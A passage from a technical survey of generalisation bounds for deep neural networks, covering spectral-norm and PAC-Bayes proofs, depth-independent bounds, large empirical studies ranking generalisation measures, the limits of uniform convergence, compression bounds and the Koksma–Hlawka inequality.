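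The proof starts with one layer. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the layer's inputs, ‖X‖ its Frobenius norm, and A the transposed weight matrix, so that XA contains the layer's outputs before the activation function. With V = 0, suppose the lengths of the weight matrix's rows add up to at most b. Then XA is a weighted sum of matrices with Frobenius norm 1, each with a rescaled column of X as one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. The coefficients in this sum add up to at most b‖X‖.

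Instead of adding all of these matrices, one can draw q of them at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and multiply their average by the total weight. The expected result is XA, with a mean squared error of at most b²‖X‖²/q. At least one draw must do as well as the average, so q = b²‖X‖²/ε², rounded up, is enough for an error of ε. If A has d rows and m columns, there are 2dm simple matrices, counting both signs, and at most (2dm)^q possible draws. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most

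q · ln(2dm).

This argument is known as Maurey's sparsification lemma. The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm, which is about 13 for a 512 × 512 matrix. If the reference matrix is nonzero, the cover is centred on it and b limits the distance from it.

The next step follows the approximation error through the network. If the approximation at layer i adds an error εᵢ, the later layers can stretch it by at most the product of their spectral norms. The total error at the output is then at most

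Σεᵢ · ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

The earlier layers also matter because they determine the size of the inputs to layer i. Those inputs have a Frobenius norm of at most ‖X‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wᵢ₋₁‖, where X now contains the network's inputs.

Each approximation of the first layer needs its own list of approximations for the second, and so on. The number of approximations for the whole network is at most the product of the numbers for the layers, so the logarithms add up. Bartlett and colleagues then divide the permitted output error ε among the layers in proportion to rᵢ^(2/3), which minimises the sum and explains the unusual exponents. The logarithm of the network's covering number is at most

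‖X‖² · R² · ln(2h²)/ε²,

where h is the largest width of any layer, including the input and output, and the norms in R stand for their permitted limits.

To bound the error rate, the proof replaces the discontinuous 0–1 loss with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a negative margin, 0 for a margin above γ, and linear in between. The ramp loss lies between the 0–1 loss and the indicator of a margin of at most γ. Its Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores is at most 2/γ, so a cover of the networks also gives a cover of their losses. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard result, combines covers at many resolutions into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

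The calculation so far assumes fixed limits on the norms and a fixed margin. Bartlett and colleagues repeat it for a grid of limits and margins, dividing the permitted failure probability among them, so the theorem also applies to values measured after training. For inputs of length B, it states that with high probability

error rate on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + (order of B · R/(γ√n)),

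leaving out logarithmic factors and a small confidence term. The ratio R/γ stays the same if the scores and γ are rescaled together.

### A network with five layers

If a network has five layers, each of spectral norm 2, the product of the spectral norms is 32. If the row lengths of each weight matrix also add up to 20, ten times the spectral norm, and the reference matrices are zero, the correction factor is 10 · 5^(3/2), or about 112. The spectral complexity is then about 3,580. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the leading term is 3,580/√50,000, or about 16.

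The bound is therefore vacuous even before including the logarithms and constants. For norm limits fixed in advance, Bartlett and colleagues give the full factor as 72 · ln(2h) · ln n. At a width of 512, this factor is about 5,400, which raises the bound to about 86,000. Reducing the leading term alone to 0.1 would take about 1.3 billion examples.

A smaller Lipschitz constant would not be enough. If every spectral norm were 1 and the row lengths added up to 10, the product of the spectral norms would be 1, but the leading term would still be 0.5 without the constants and about 2,700 with them.

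A sharper estimate of the whole network's Lipschitz constant, such as LipSDP's, cannot replace the product of spectral norms either. The covering proof requires separate bounds on the inputs to each layer and on the stretching by all later layers, and the constant of the whole network provides neither. The product of the spectral norms is only an upper bound on that constant, although *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the product of the squared norms as the global Lipschitz constant.

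### The PAC-Bayes proof

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derive a similar bound in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* by adding random noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the expected error of a randomised predictor using the distance between two distributions over its weights, one fixed before training and one chosen afterwards. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the first distribution is normal noise around zero and the second is the same noise around the trained weights w, the divergence is

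‖w‖²/(2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise gives a smaller divergence, but the noise must not change the predictions too much.

The Lipschitz calculation determines how much noise the network can tolerate. Let Uᵢ be the noise added to Wᵢ, with ‖Uᵢ‖ at most ‖Wᵢ‖/k. For inputs of length at most B, the output of a ReLU network then changes by at most

e · B · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖ · Σ(‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖).

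The factor e appears because the noise can multiply each layer's norm by up to 1 + 1/k, and (1 + 1/k)ᵏ is less than e. Neyshabur and colleagues choose σ so that, with probability at least ½, no score changes by more than γ/4 on any permitted input. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it then changes by at most γ/2, which is small enough to transfer the result from the noisy network back to the original one.

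Their leading term is

(B/γ) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖ · k · √(h · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²)/n),

where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. If all layers are alike and all units have incoming weights of the same length, this equals the leading term from the spectral complexity with zero reference matrices. In other cases it is larger. Bartlett and colleagues therefore note that the PAC-Bayes bound never improves on theirs, apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier version of their own bound used the sum of all absolute weights instead of the row lengths, and the PAC-Bayes bound could be much better than that version for dense matrices.

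The order of the bounds can still change when the constants are explicit. If the matrices in the five-layer example have rank one and width 512, the permitted noise is about 0.000004 per weight, roughly a thousandth of a typical weight. The PAC-Bayes bound is then about 13,000, which is less than 86,000, but both values are far above 1 and so place no useful limit on an error rate.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on the number of parameters, whose leading term is kh/√n. Even if the product of spectral norms times B/γ is only 1, their bound is smaller only if

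‖Wᵢ‖_F < √(h/k) · ‖Wᵢ‖.

For a square matrix with h rows, this means that the average squared singular value must be less than 1/k of the largest. Orthogonal matrices don't meet this condition in networks with more than one layer, because their singular values are all equal. This generalisation bound therefore works poorly for the networks with the most dependable Lipschitz constants.

Optimising the noise for a particular network, instead of deriving it from norms, can give tighter PAC-Bayes bounds. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) describes how this approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for networks with random weights. Such a bound applies to the randomised network and is calculated without a worst-case product of layer constants.

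### Reducing the dependence on depth

Bartlett and colleagues describe their bound as independent of the number of layers except in logarithmic terms. But if the reference matrices are zero, every rᵢ is at least 1, so the sum in the spectral complexity contributes a factor of at least k^(3/2). Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that the bound is therefore trivial once k reaches the order of n^(1/3), or about 37 layers for 50,000 examples, even if the product of spectral norms is 1.

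They argue from a simple example that extra depth need not make learning harder. Suppose the first layer reduces the input to one number, and each later layer multiplies that number by a weight and applies ReLU. If the product of the first layer's norm and the later weights is at most M, the network computes a function of the form ReLU(w·x), with ‖w‖ ≤ M, however many layers it has. The gap for this class is of order MB/√n, so a bound that grows with depth overstates it.

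An older method, called peeling, removes one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity. Each removal contributes the layer's Frobenius norm and a factor of 2 from the activation function, which gives 2ᵏ for the whole network. Golowich and colleagues apply an exponential function before removing the layers and take a logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 are then inside the logarithm, where they add up to k ln 2 instead of multiplying the bound. After choosing the scale of the exponential, they obtain a complexity of at most

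B · (√(2k ln 2) + 1) · ‖W₁‖_F · … · ‖Wₖ‖_F/√n

for a ReLU network with one output. At 20 layers, the new factor is about 6.3, compared with about a million for 2ᵏ.

The bound still contains the product of the Frobenius norms. In the five-layer example with rank-one matrices, this product is 32 and the complexity is at most 0.52. If each matrix instead has four singular values equal to 2, each Frobenius norm doubles and the bound becomes 32 times as large, about 17. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) note in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that the required number of examples grows as rᵏ when all spectral norms are 1 and each matrix has r equal nonzero singular values.

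Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that contains neither depth nor width. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than that of the spectral norms, a very deep network must have a layer whose matrix is nearly rank one. That layer passes on little more than a single number, so the layers after it act as a Lipschitz function of one variable. The network is then close to a shallow network followed by such a function, which is much easier to cover.

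Removing the dependence on depth slows the bound's decay from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/4). With 50,000 examples, and ignoring further logarithms, it improves on the version with √k only if k is above about 224 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two norm products. It also assumes that the product of the Frobenius norms stays bounded as layers are added. As Golowich and colleagues acknowledge, this is restrictive, since a norm of 2 in every layer makes the product grow as 2ᵏ.

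Limits on the spectral norms alone cannot give a size-independent bound at the usual rate. Golowich and colleagues show that the complexity of such a class can be at least of order

B · (product of the spectral-norm limits) · √(h/n),

so it grows with the width h. The result also shows that the product is unavoidable in general if the only information about a network is a limit on each layer's norm.

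*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) later removed the dependence on size under weaker conditions, but its guarantee requires far more examples. The paper limits the Frobenius norm only in the first layer and uses spectral norms for the others. In its basic case, with one matrix of Frobenius norm at most B, reaching accuracy ε takes about 2^(B²/ε²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that would be about 10³⁰ examples.

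### Using activations and Jacobians measured on the data

In 2019, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma replaced the worst-case products with quantities measured on the training examples, including the length of the activations at each layer and the norm of the Jacobian between layers. In the five-layer example, the first four layers could turn an input of length 1 into an activation of length 16. If the longest activation they produce on the training data has length 2, using that length lowers that part of the bound by a factor of eight. Using the measured Jacobian norms can similarly lower the estimate of how much later layers stretch their inputs.

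Activations and Jacobians that stay within chosen limits on the training set may exceed them on new data. Wei and Ma therefore change the loss so that it also rises when an activation or Jacobian exceeds its limit. The changed loss is never lower than the original, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the original expected loss. On the training data, where the limits hold, the two losses are equal.

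The changed loss is also less sensitive to errors at each hidden layer, because it is already high wherever the network would amplify them too much, so the covering argument can use the chosen limits instead of the products of spectral norms. Ledent and colleagues call this loss function augmentation and say that it greatly reduces the exponential dependence on depth. Wei and Ma's original theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it does not directly cover ReLU.

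The improvement could be large, because product bounds such as the one for ResNet50 can far exceed the measured Jacobian norms. But the new bound still sums contributions from all layers and includes norms of the weight matrices, so it can be vacuous even when the Jacobians are small.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Training often produces weight matrices of approximately low rank, and Ledent and colleagues use this in their bound. For each layer, they choose a number p between 0 and 2 and add up the singular values raised to the power p. At p = 0 the sum is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. In the proof, they separate large singular values from small ones, then count the parameters needed for the large ones and use a norm bound for the rest.

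The product of spectral norms then appears in the bound only to the power p/(p + 2), which is at most ½. At p = 0, it disappears outside the logarithms, leaving a term of order

√((k/n) · Σ rank(Wᵢ) · (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁)),

where hᵢ and hᵢ₋₁ are the output and input widths of layer i. The theorem allows a separate p for each layer, chosen after training.

The following table applies these formulas to networks with ten layers, each of width 512 and spectral norm 1. It assumes 50,000 inputs of length 1, a margin of 1, zero reference matrices and rows of equal length, and omits constants and logarithms.

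| What the bound uses | Orthogonal matrices | Matrices of rank 10 with equal singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms, with √k | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,414 |
| Spectral complexity | 72 | 10 |
| PAC-Bayes with normal noise | 72 | 10 |
| Number of parameters | 23 | 23 |
| Ranks, with p = 0 | 32 | 4.5 |

These values come from the correction factors for the number of possible weight matrices, not from a loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant, since the product of spectral norms is 1 in both columns. Low rank reduces those factors, but not enough to bring any of the bounds below 1.

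*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the approach to transformers. Earlier bounds could contain a factor Cᵏ, where C combines the Lipschitz constants and spectral norms in a block. In the new bound, using the same p for all matrices reduces this factor to C^(kp/(p + 2)). For C = 2 and k = 12 blocks, it falls from 4,096 to 16 at p = 1 and to 1 at p = 0. Choosing p separately for attention and feedforward matrices can tighten the bound further, because the singular values of attention matrices often decay faster.

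The bound still depends on the hidden dimension N. At p = 0, its leading factor is k · √(N · rank). With k = 12 blocks and N = 768, this factor is about 330 even at rank one, which exceeds √n ≈ 224 for n = 50,000 training sequences. At full rank the factor is about 9,200, so the leading term would fall below 1 only with more than about 85 million independent sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms.

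Sakai and Imaizumi compared approximations to the leading factors of their bound and an earlier norm-based bound, using small BERT models of different sizes. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and hidden dimension, but this comparison does not establish a non-vacuous error bound for BERT. Their theorem covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per block and no residual connections. The transformer's normalisation keeps every token vector's length at most 1, which avoids the unbounded Lipschitz constant of standard attention.

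*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) instead restricts the class to networks whose weights stay close to their initial values during gradient descent. Controlling Lipschitz constants only near those values avoids a factor in earlier analyses that grows exponentially with depth. The paper leaves open whether a similar estimate holds when the width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size, so the result depends on the networks being wide as well as on how they are trained.

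*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead defines the class through a measure of variation for deep networks. In almost all the cases it covers, the bound on the Rademacher complexity grows explicitly with the depth k by a factor of at most √k if a constant of the activation function is at most 1, and at most k if that constant is larger, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A factor of √k grows slowly with depth, but the complexity can still be large because the bound also depends on the size of the functions in the class.

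## Do the spectral bounds explain generalisation?

There are three ways to test a generalisation bound: check whether its value is below 100% error, whether it ranks networks by their actual generalisation gaps, and whether it shrinks as the training set grows. Spectral bounds, which contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, do badly on the first test. The bound on the error rate was about 86,000 for the five-layer example in the previous section. Spectral bounds could still explain generalisation if they were too large by roughly the same factor for every network, because networks with lower bounds would then have smaller gaps.

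### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement when they published their bound. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones, using plain gradient descent without weight decay or normalisation. The network can fit both sets of labels. But random labels carry no information about new images, so a network that memorises them gets about 90% of new examples wrong when there are ten equally common classes. A bound that depends only on which labellings the architecture can fit gives the same value in both cases.

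The product of the spectral norms followed the generalisation gap closely, while the overall Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The published plot shows only that the curves have similar shapes, because Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the product to make the two curves for random labels meet. The product also kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

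They then divided each training example's margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, as in their bound. The margins for true and random labels had looked similar before this step, but afterwards the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is harder, and the margins on CIFAR-100 were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

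The spectral measure therefore changes with the difficulty of the data when the architecture and training method stay the same. These experiments don't show whether it predicts which of two differently trained networks will do better on the same data.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST with varying numbers of training examples. The networks had five layers of width 1,024, and the weights were updated after each example. They stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so that they could use the same margin in every bound.

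The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the related PAC-Bayes bound both divide by √n, but they still rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data thus cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

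Choosing a larger margin did not remove the growth. The bounds grew less when each update used a larger batch of examples, so the size of the effect depends on how one trains the network. The parameter-counting bound from the previous section, kh/√n, is also vacuous here, at about 21 with all 60,000 MNIST images, but it shrinks as data are added.

### An example that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all of these bounds. A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the absolute difference between training and expected loss for every function in a class at once. They construct a problem in which a classifier generalises almost perfectly but every such bound is nearly vacuous.

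Each input has two parts. The first, x₁, equals 2yu, where the label y is 1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second, x₂, consists of D coordinates of normal noise, each with variance 32/D. Training starts a linear classifier at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1, which gives the weights

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σyᵢx₂ᵢ,

where x₂ᵢ is the noise in training example i. The first part of the weights points in the right direction, and the second is a sum of the training set's noise.

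Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label, behaves as follows:

- On a new example, the first part contributes 4. The new noise is almost perpendicular to w₂ and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so only about 0.004% of new examples end up below zero.
- On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy inside w₂, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
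- On a training example with its noise reversed, from x₂ to −x₂, the 32 changes sign. The total is about −28, so the classifier gets every such example wrong.

Reversing the noise in a training set S gives an equally likely set S′, because normally distributed noise is symmetric. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on training sets with a total probability of at most δ, but on all others it must hold for every function at once. If δ is at most ¼, the bound therefore holds on both S and S′ with probability at least ½. When it does, it must cover the classifier trained on S and evaluated on S′. That classifier's expected error is almost 0 and its error on S′ is 100%, so the bound on the difference between the two must be close to 1.

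Shrinking the class of functions doesn't help, because the argument uses only classifiers that the training method produces, all of which have tiny test error. Setting w₂ to zero would leave a classifier with few parameters, for which ordinary bounds are non-vacuous, but the theorem shows that two-sided uniform convergence can't extend such a bound to the original classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point straight to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and switched its label. The network still predicted the old label for every point, so it misclassified the whole set, even though this set was as likely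 to be drawn as the original.

The theorem concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. It covers bounds that give each function its own value, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one-sided form, are also nearly vacuous in their settings. It does not cover truly one-sided bounds, or arguments based on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained function changes when the data change slightly. It also does not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats. This means it does not apply to networks trained with a penalty on their Lipschitz constant.

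Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that, for ordinary deep networks, gradient descent finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data, and that these fluctuations rarely affect new examples.

### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Their result is compatible with the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability in that theorem is a property of the whole learning problem, so one algorithm may still do well on one distribution without uniform convergence.

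Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails when applied directly to the trained function h, but apply it to a substitute function Q instead. The generalisation gap of h is the sum of three terms:

1. the expected loss of h minus the expected loss of Q;
2. the generalisation gap of Q;
3. the training loss of Q minus the training loss of h.

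Only the gap of Q needs a uniform bound. The other two terms require separate arguments.

Their main example is linear regression with more coefficients than data points, where the algorithm picks the smallest coefficients that fit the noisy data exactly. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the gap of this solution approaches the variance of the noise. Negrea and colleagues prove that a uniform bound on any class likely to contain the solution still exceeds 1.5 times that variance for arbitrarily large samples. They take Q to be the solution that the same algorithm would find if the labels had no noise. Q's gap has a uniform bound that shrinks to zero, and its training loss on the noisy labels is the average squared noise. Adding the three terms gives a useful bound for the original solution.

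They also analyse a classification example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, where discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to make uniform convergence work. The reply shows that uniform convergence can still help explain generalisation. It does not give a numerical bound for a trained image classifier, since finding Q in the regression example requires the noise-free labels, which nobody has in practice.

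### Ranking thousands of networks

The largest tests of ranking began with *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total number of networks above 10,000. They stopped training every network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 so that differences in training loss couldn't predict the generalisation gap.

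Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. τ is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees, and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap. They also computed a score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. This reduces the credit a measure gets for tracking only one setting.

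| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

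The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then sums these products over all paths. Sharpness depends on the size of the smallest weight change that raises the training error above 10%. The last row gives a reference value for how hard the ranking task is.

Spectral complexity ranks the networks in roughly the reverse order of their generalisation gaps. Leaving ties aside, a τ of −0.537 means that the network with the higher spectral complexity had the smaller gap in about 77% of pairs. Depth accounts for much of this reversal, because deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller gaps, while each additional layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms. When only depth varied, the correlation was −0.908, almost the same as for the number of parameters.

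But the correlation was negative for all seven settings, so depth isn't the whole explanation. More dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually reduced the gap but was associated with larger norms. Using zero matrices instead of the initial weights as the reference improved the correlations, but they stayed negative. Margins alone predicted the gap only weakly.

These results are compatible with the AlexNet experiments, in which Bartlett and colleagues changed the labels but kept the network's design fixed. Jiang and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and changed everything else. They warn that random labels alter the dataset artificially, so agreement on such tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

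### Averages can hide failures

A measure can score well on average but always fail in a particular setting. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges each measure by its worst case. It compares pairs of networks that differ in one respect, such as having two layers instead of three, and counts how often the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap. It covers 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons, leaving out pairs whose gaps differ by no more than random noise.

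In the worst case, no measure beat a coin flip, because for each one there was at least one change whose effect it predicted wrongly with every random seed. Results for single settings were more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although bounds based on Frobenius norms sometimes grew as data was added, mainly for shallow, narrow networks. All the measures had trouble predicting the effects of depth and width. Norm-based measures were better than the others at predicting the effect of the learning rate. On average, path norms again did well and spectral measures did badly.

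The width results reflect how little there was for any measure to predict. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference in the generalisation gap larger than the noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the worst-case standard, which is severe, to find out where a measure works. They do not expect a theory to cover every possible change. They also point out that a bound can match the test error without identifying what causes that error. For a linear classifier, multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change any predictions, but it makes a bound based on the weights' norm ten times as large. The bound can be accurate for trained weights only because the data and the algorithm together determine their size.

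### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can shift the path norm by several orders of magnitude. They trained ResNet50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With one common optimiser, the path norm began near 10⁵ and fell steadily as data were added. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. When Adam's learning rate was reduced tenfold, the path norm began between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

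The same tenfold change in learning rate also reversed the effect of corrupted labels on the path norm. Bartlett and colleagues used a single learning rate, so their experiments don't show whether the separation between true and random labels would persist under such a change.

Zhang and Louis also scored how much each measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error. Spectral measures of distance from the initial weights were unstable, like path norms, whereas parameter counts were stable. They also prove that, in networks with normalisation layers, changing the training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure that depends only on the size of the weights then grows while test error stays the same. A product bound that includes the normalisation layers can avoid this problem, because those layers divide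 by a correspondingly larger number.

Some researchers want a measure to be sensitive to the optimiser, since the optimiser can affect how well a network generalises. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes, but they object to large changes in the measure when the test error stays the same.

### Non-vacuous bounds from other methods

Bounds below 100% do exist for deep networks. One method is compression. Suppose one can describe a trained network in b bits, using a code fixed before training. It is then one of at most 2ᵇ functions. A function with an error rate above ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability less than e^(−εn), so the chance that any such function on the list fits all the examples is at most 2ᵇe^(−εn). With probability at least 1 − δ, a network that makes no training errors therefore has an error rate of at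 most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

For 50,000 examples, a network stored in 10,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 14%. A million weights stored at 32 bits each would give about 44,000%, so the bound is useful only if the network still performs well after heavy compression. The calculation does not require a Lipschitz constant.

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes theory and obtained the tightest bounds of this type. Zhang and Louis accept that the bounds are tight but dispute that they explain generalisation. Much of the size of each bound comes from the compressed network's training error, which is large and grows with the amount of data until it is close to that network's test error. The complexity measure stays almost flat as the training set grows, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original network often makes almost no training errors, so a bound dominated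 by the compressed network's errors may reflect the compression more than the original network.

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability P that random weights give a function that fits the training labels. Apart from small terms, the bound on the error rate is about ln(1/P)/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and P = e^(−1,000), the bound would be about 10%. In their tests, the bound was close to the actual error, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, and fell at about the right rate as data were added.

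The bound thus passed all three tests, but under restricted conditions. The calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks, and the experiments reduced each dataset to two classes. The guarantee also applies to a randomly chosen function that fits the data, rather than to the network that training produced. Because the bound does not depend on the optimiser, it cannot explain why one training method works better than another.

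*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) claims in its full title that its bounds require no modification of the trained models. That would remove the main restriction on compression bounds, which apply only to the compressed network.

### Whether newer Lipschitz-based bounds are non-vacuous

Since the large ranking studies, theorists have derived bounds that depend less on the product of spectral norms. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) combines norms with parameter counts in a bound for networks in which most weights are zero or nearly zero. This bound depends less strongly on the margin and the spectral product than Bartlett and colleagues' bound does. When most weights are exactly zero, it grows with the number of nonzero weights.

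*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps information about the network's activations instead of bounding their size by a product of spectral norms. It claims rates that can be exponentially tighter than those of product bounds. Product bounds can be too large by many orders of magnitude, so even an exponential improvement could leave a vacuous bound.

For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the generalisation error using the path norm of the change in the weights during training. These networks have only two layers of weights, so there is no long product of layer norms to control, and the result leaves the question open for deep networks.

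Most attempts to find tight bounds for deep networks have failed. Zhang and Louis list four exceptions, published between 2017 and 2022, and all four are PAC-Bayes bounds that do not rely on a product of layer constants. None of the spectral or other Lipschitz-based results described here has given an error bound below 100% for a practical deep network. According to Zhang and Louis, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that no single bound can be tight in all cases when networks have far more parameters than they need to fit the data.

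## Bounds from the variation of the loss as a function of activations

The spectral bounds are loose because they hold for every network whose weights stay within given limits. The inequality from numerical integration, which bounds the error by variation times discrepancy, applies to one function at a time. *Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory* (Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the loss of a single trained network as a function of the activations in one of its layers.

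### Hardy–Krause variation

With two variables, adding up rises and falls is not enough, because one also needs to measure how much the effect of one variable depends on the other. Take a function f on the unit square and a rectangle that runs from a₁ to b₁ in one direction and from a₂ to b₂ in the other. The combination

f(b₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₂) − f(b₁, a₂) + f(a₁, a₂)

is the change in f when t₁ crosses the rectangle along its upper side, minus the same change along its lower side. To get the cross-term of f, cut the square into a grid of rectangles, add up the absolute values of these combinations, and take the supremum over all grids.

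The Hardy–Krause variation of f is the cross-term plus the total variation of f along the edge t₂ = 1 and along the edge t₁ = 1. For d variables it has 2ᵈ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty set of coordinates, with the other coordinates held at 1. If f is smooth enough, each term is the integral of the absolute value of the mixed derivative taken once with respect to each coordinate in its set.

The function t₁ + t₂ rises by 1 along each of the two edges and has no cross-term, so its variation is 2. The function t₁t₂ also rises by 1 along each edge, but its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, which adds a cross-term of 1, so its variation is 3. The product of ten coordinates has variation 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, although its values stay between 0 and 1.

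Reversing the direction of the axes can change a function's Hardy–Krause variation, but not its total variation. The function (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) is t₁t₂ with both axes reversed, but its Hardy–Krause variation is only 1 because it is zero along the edges t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 1.

### The Koksma–Hlawka inequality

The star discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of points in the box and the box's true probability. Suppose the distribution is uniform on the unit square. For a single point in the centre, the difference is largest for the box that just contains the point. This box has area 1/4 and holds the only point, so the discrepancy is 3/4. For four points, one in the centre of each quarter of the square, the difference is largest for the box that reaches to (3/4, 3/4). This box has area 9/16 and holds all four points,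 so the discrepancy is 7/16.

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality is the bound from numerical integration with these two measures:

|average of f over the points − expected value of f| ≤ (variation of f) · (discrepancy of the points).

Koksma proved the Koksma-Hlawka inequality for one variable in 1942, and Hlawka proved it for several in 1961. The classical version assumes a uniform distribution, which activations rarely have. In *Functions of Bounded Variation, Signed Measures, and a General Koksma-Hlawka Inequality*, Aistleitner and Dick (2014) prove the inequality for any probability distribution on the unit cube and credit Götz with an overlooked proof from 2002.

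In one dimension the proof is short. A smooth function satisfies

f(x) = f(1) − ∫ₓ¹ f′(t) dt,

so the slope at t contributes to f(x) only when x is at most t. Let Fₙ(t) be the share of sample points up to t, and F(t) the probability of a value up to t. Averaging the formula over the sample weights each slope by Fₙ(t), and taking the expected value weights it by F(t). Subtracting gives

average − expected value = ∫₀¹ f′(t) · (F(t) − Fₙ(t)) dt.

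The difference between F and Fₙ is at most the discrepancy, and the integral of |f′| is the total variation. The error is therefore at most the discrepancy times the total variation.

For example, take f(x) = x, the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and the two sample points 0.2 and 0.4. The sample average is 0.3 and the expected value is 0.5, so the error is 0.2. Both points lie in [0, 0.4], which has probability 0.4, so the discrepancy is 0.6. Since f has variation 1, the bound is also 0.6, three times the error. A step function that equals 1 up to and including 0.4 and 0 beyond it also has variation 1, but its sample average is 1 and its expected value is 0.4, so the error equals the bound.

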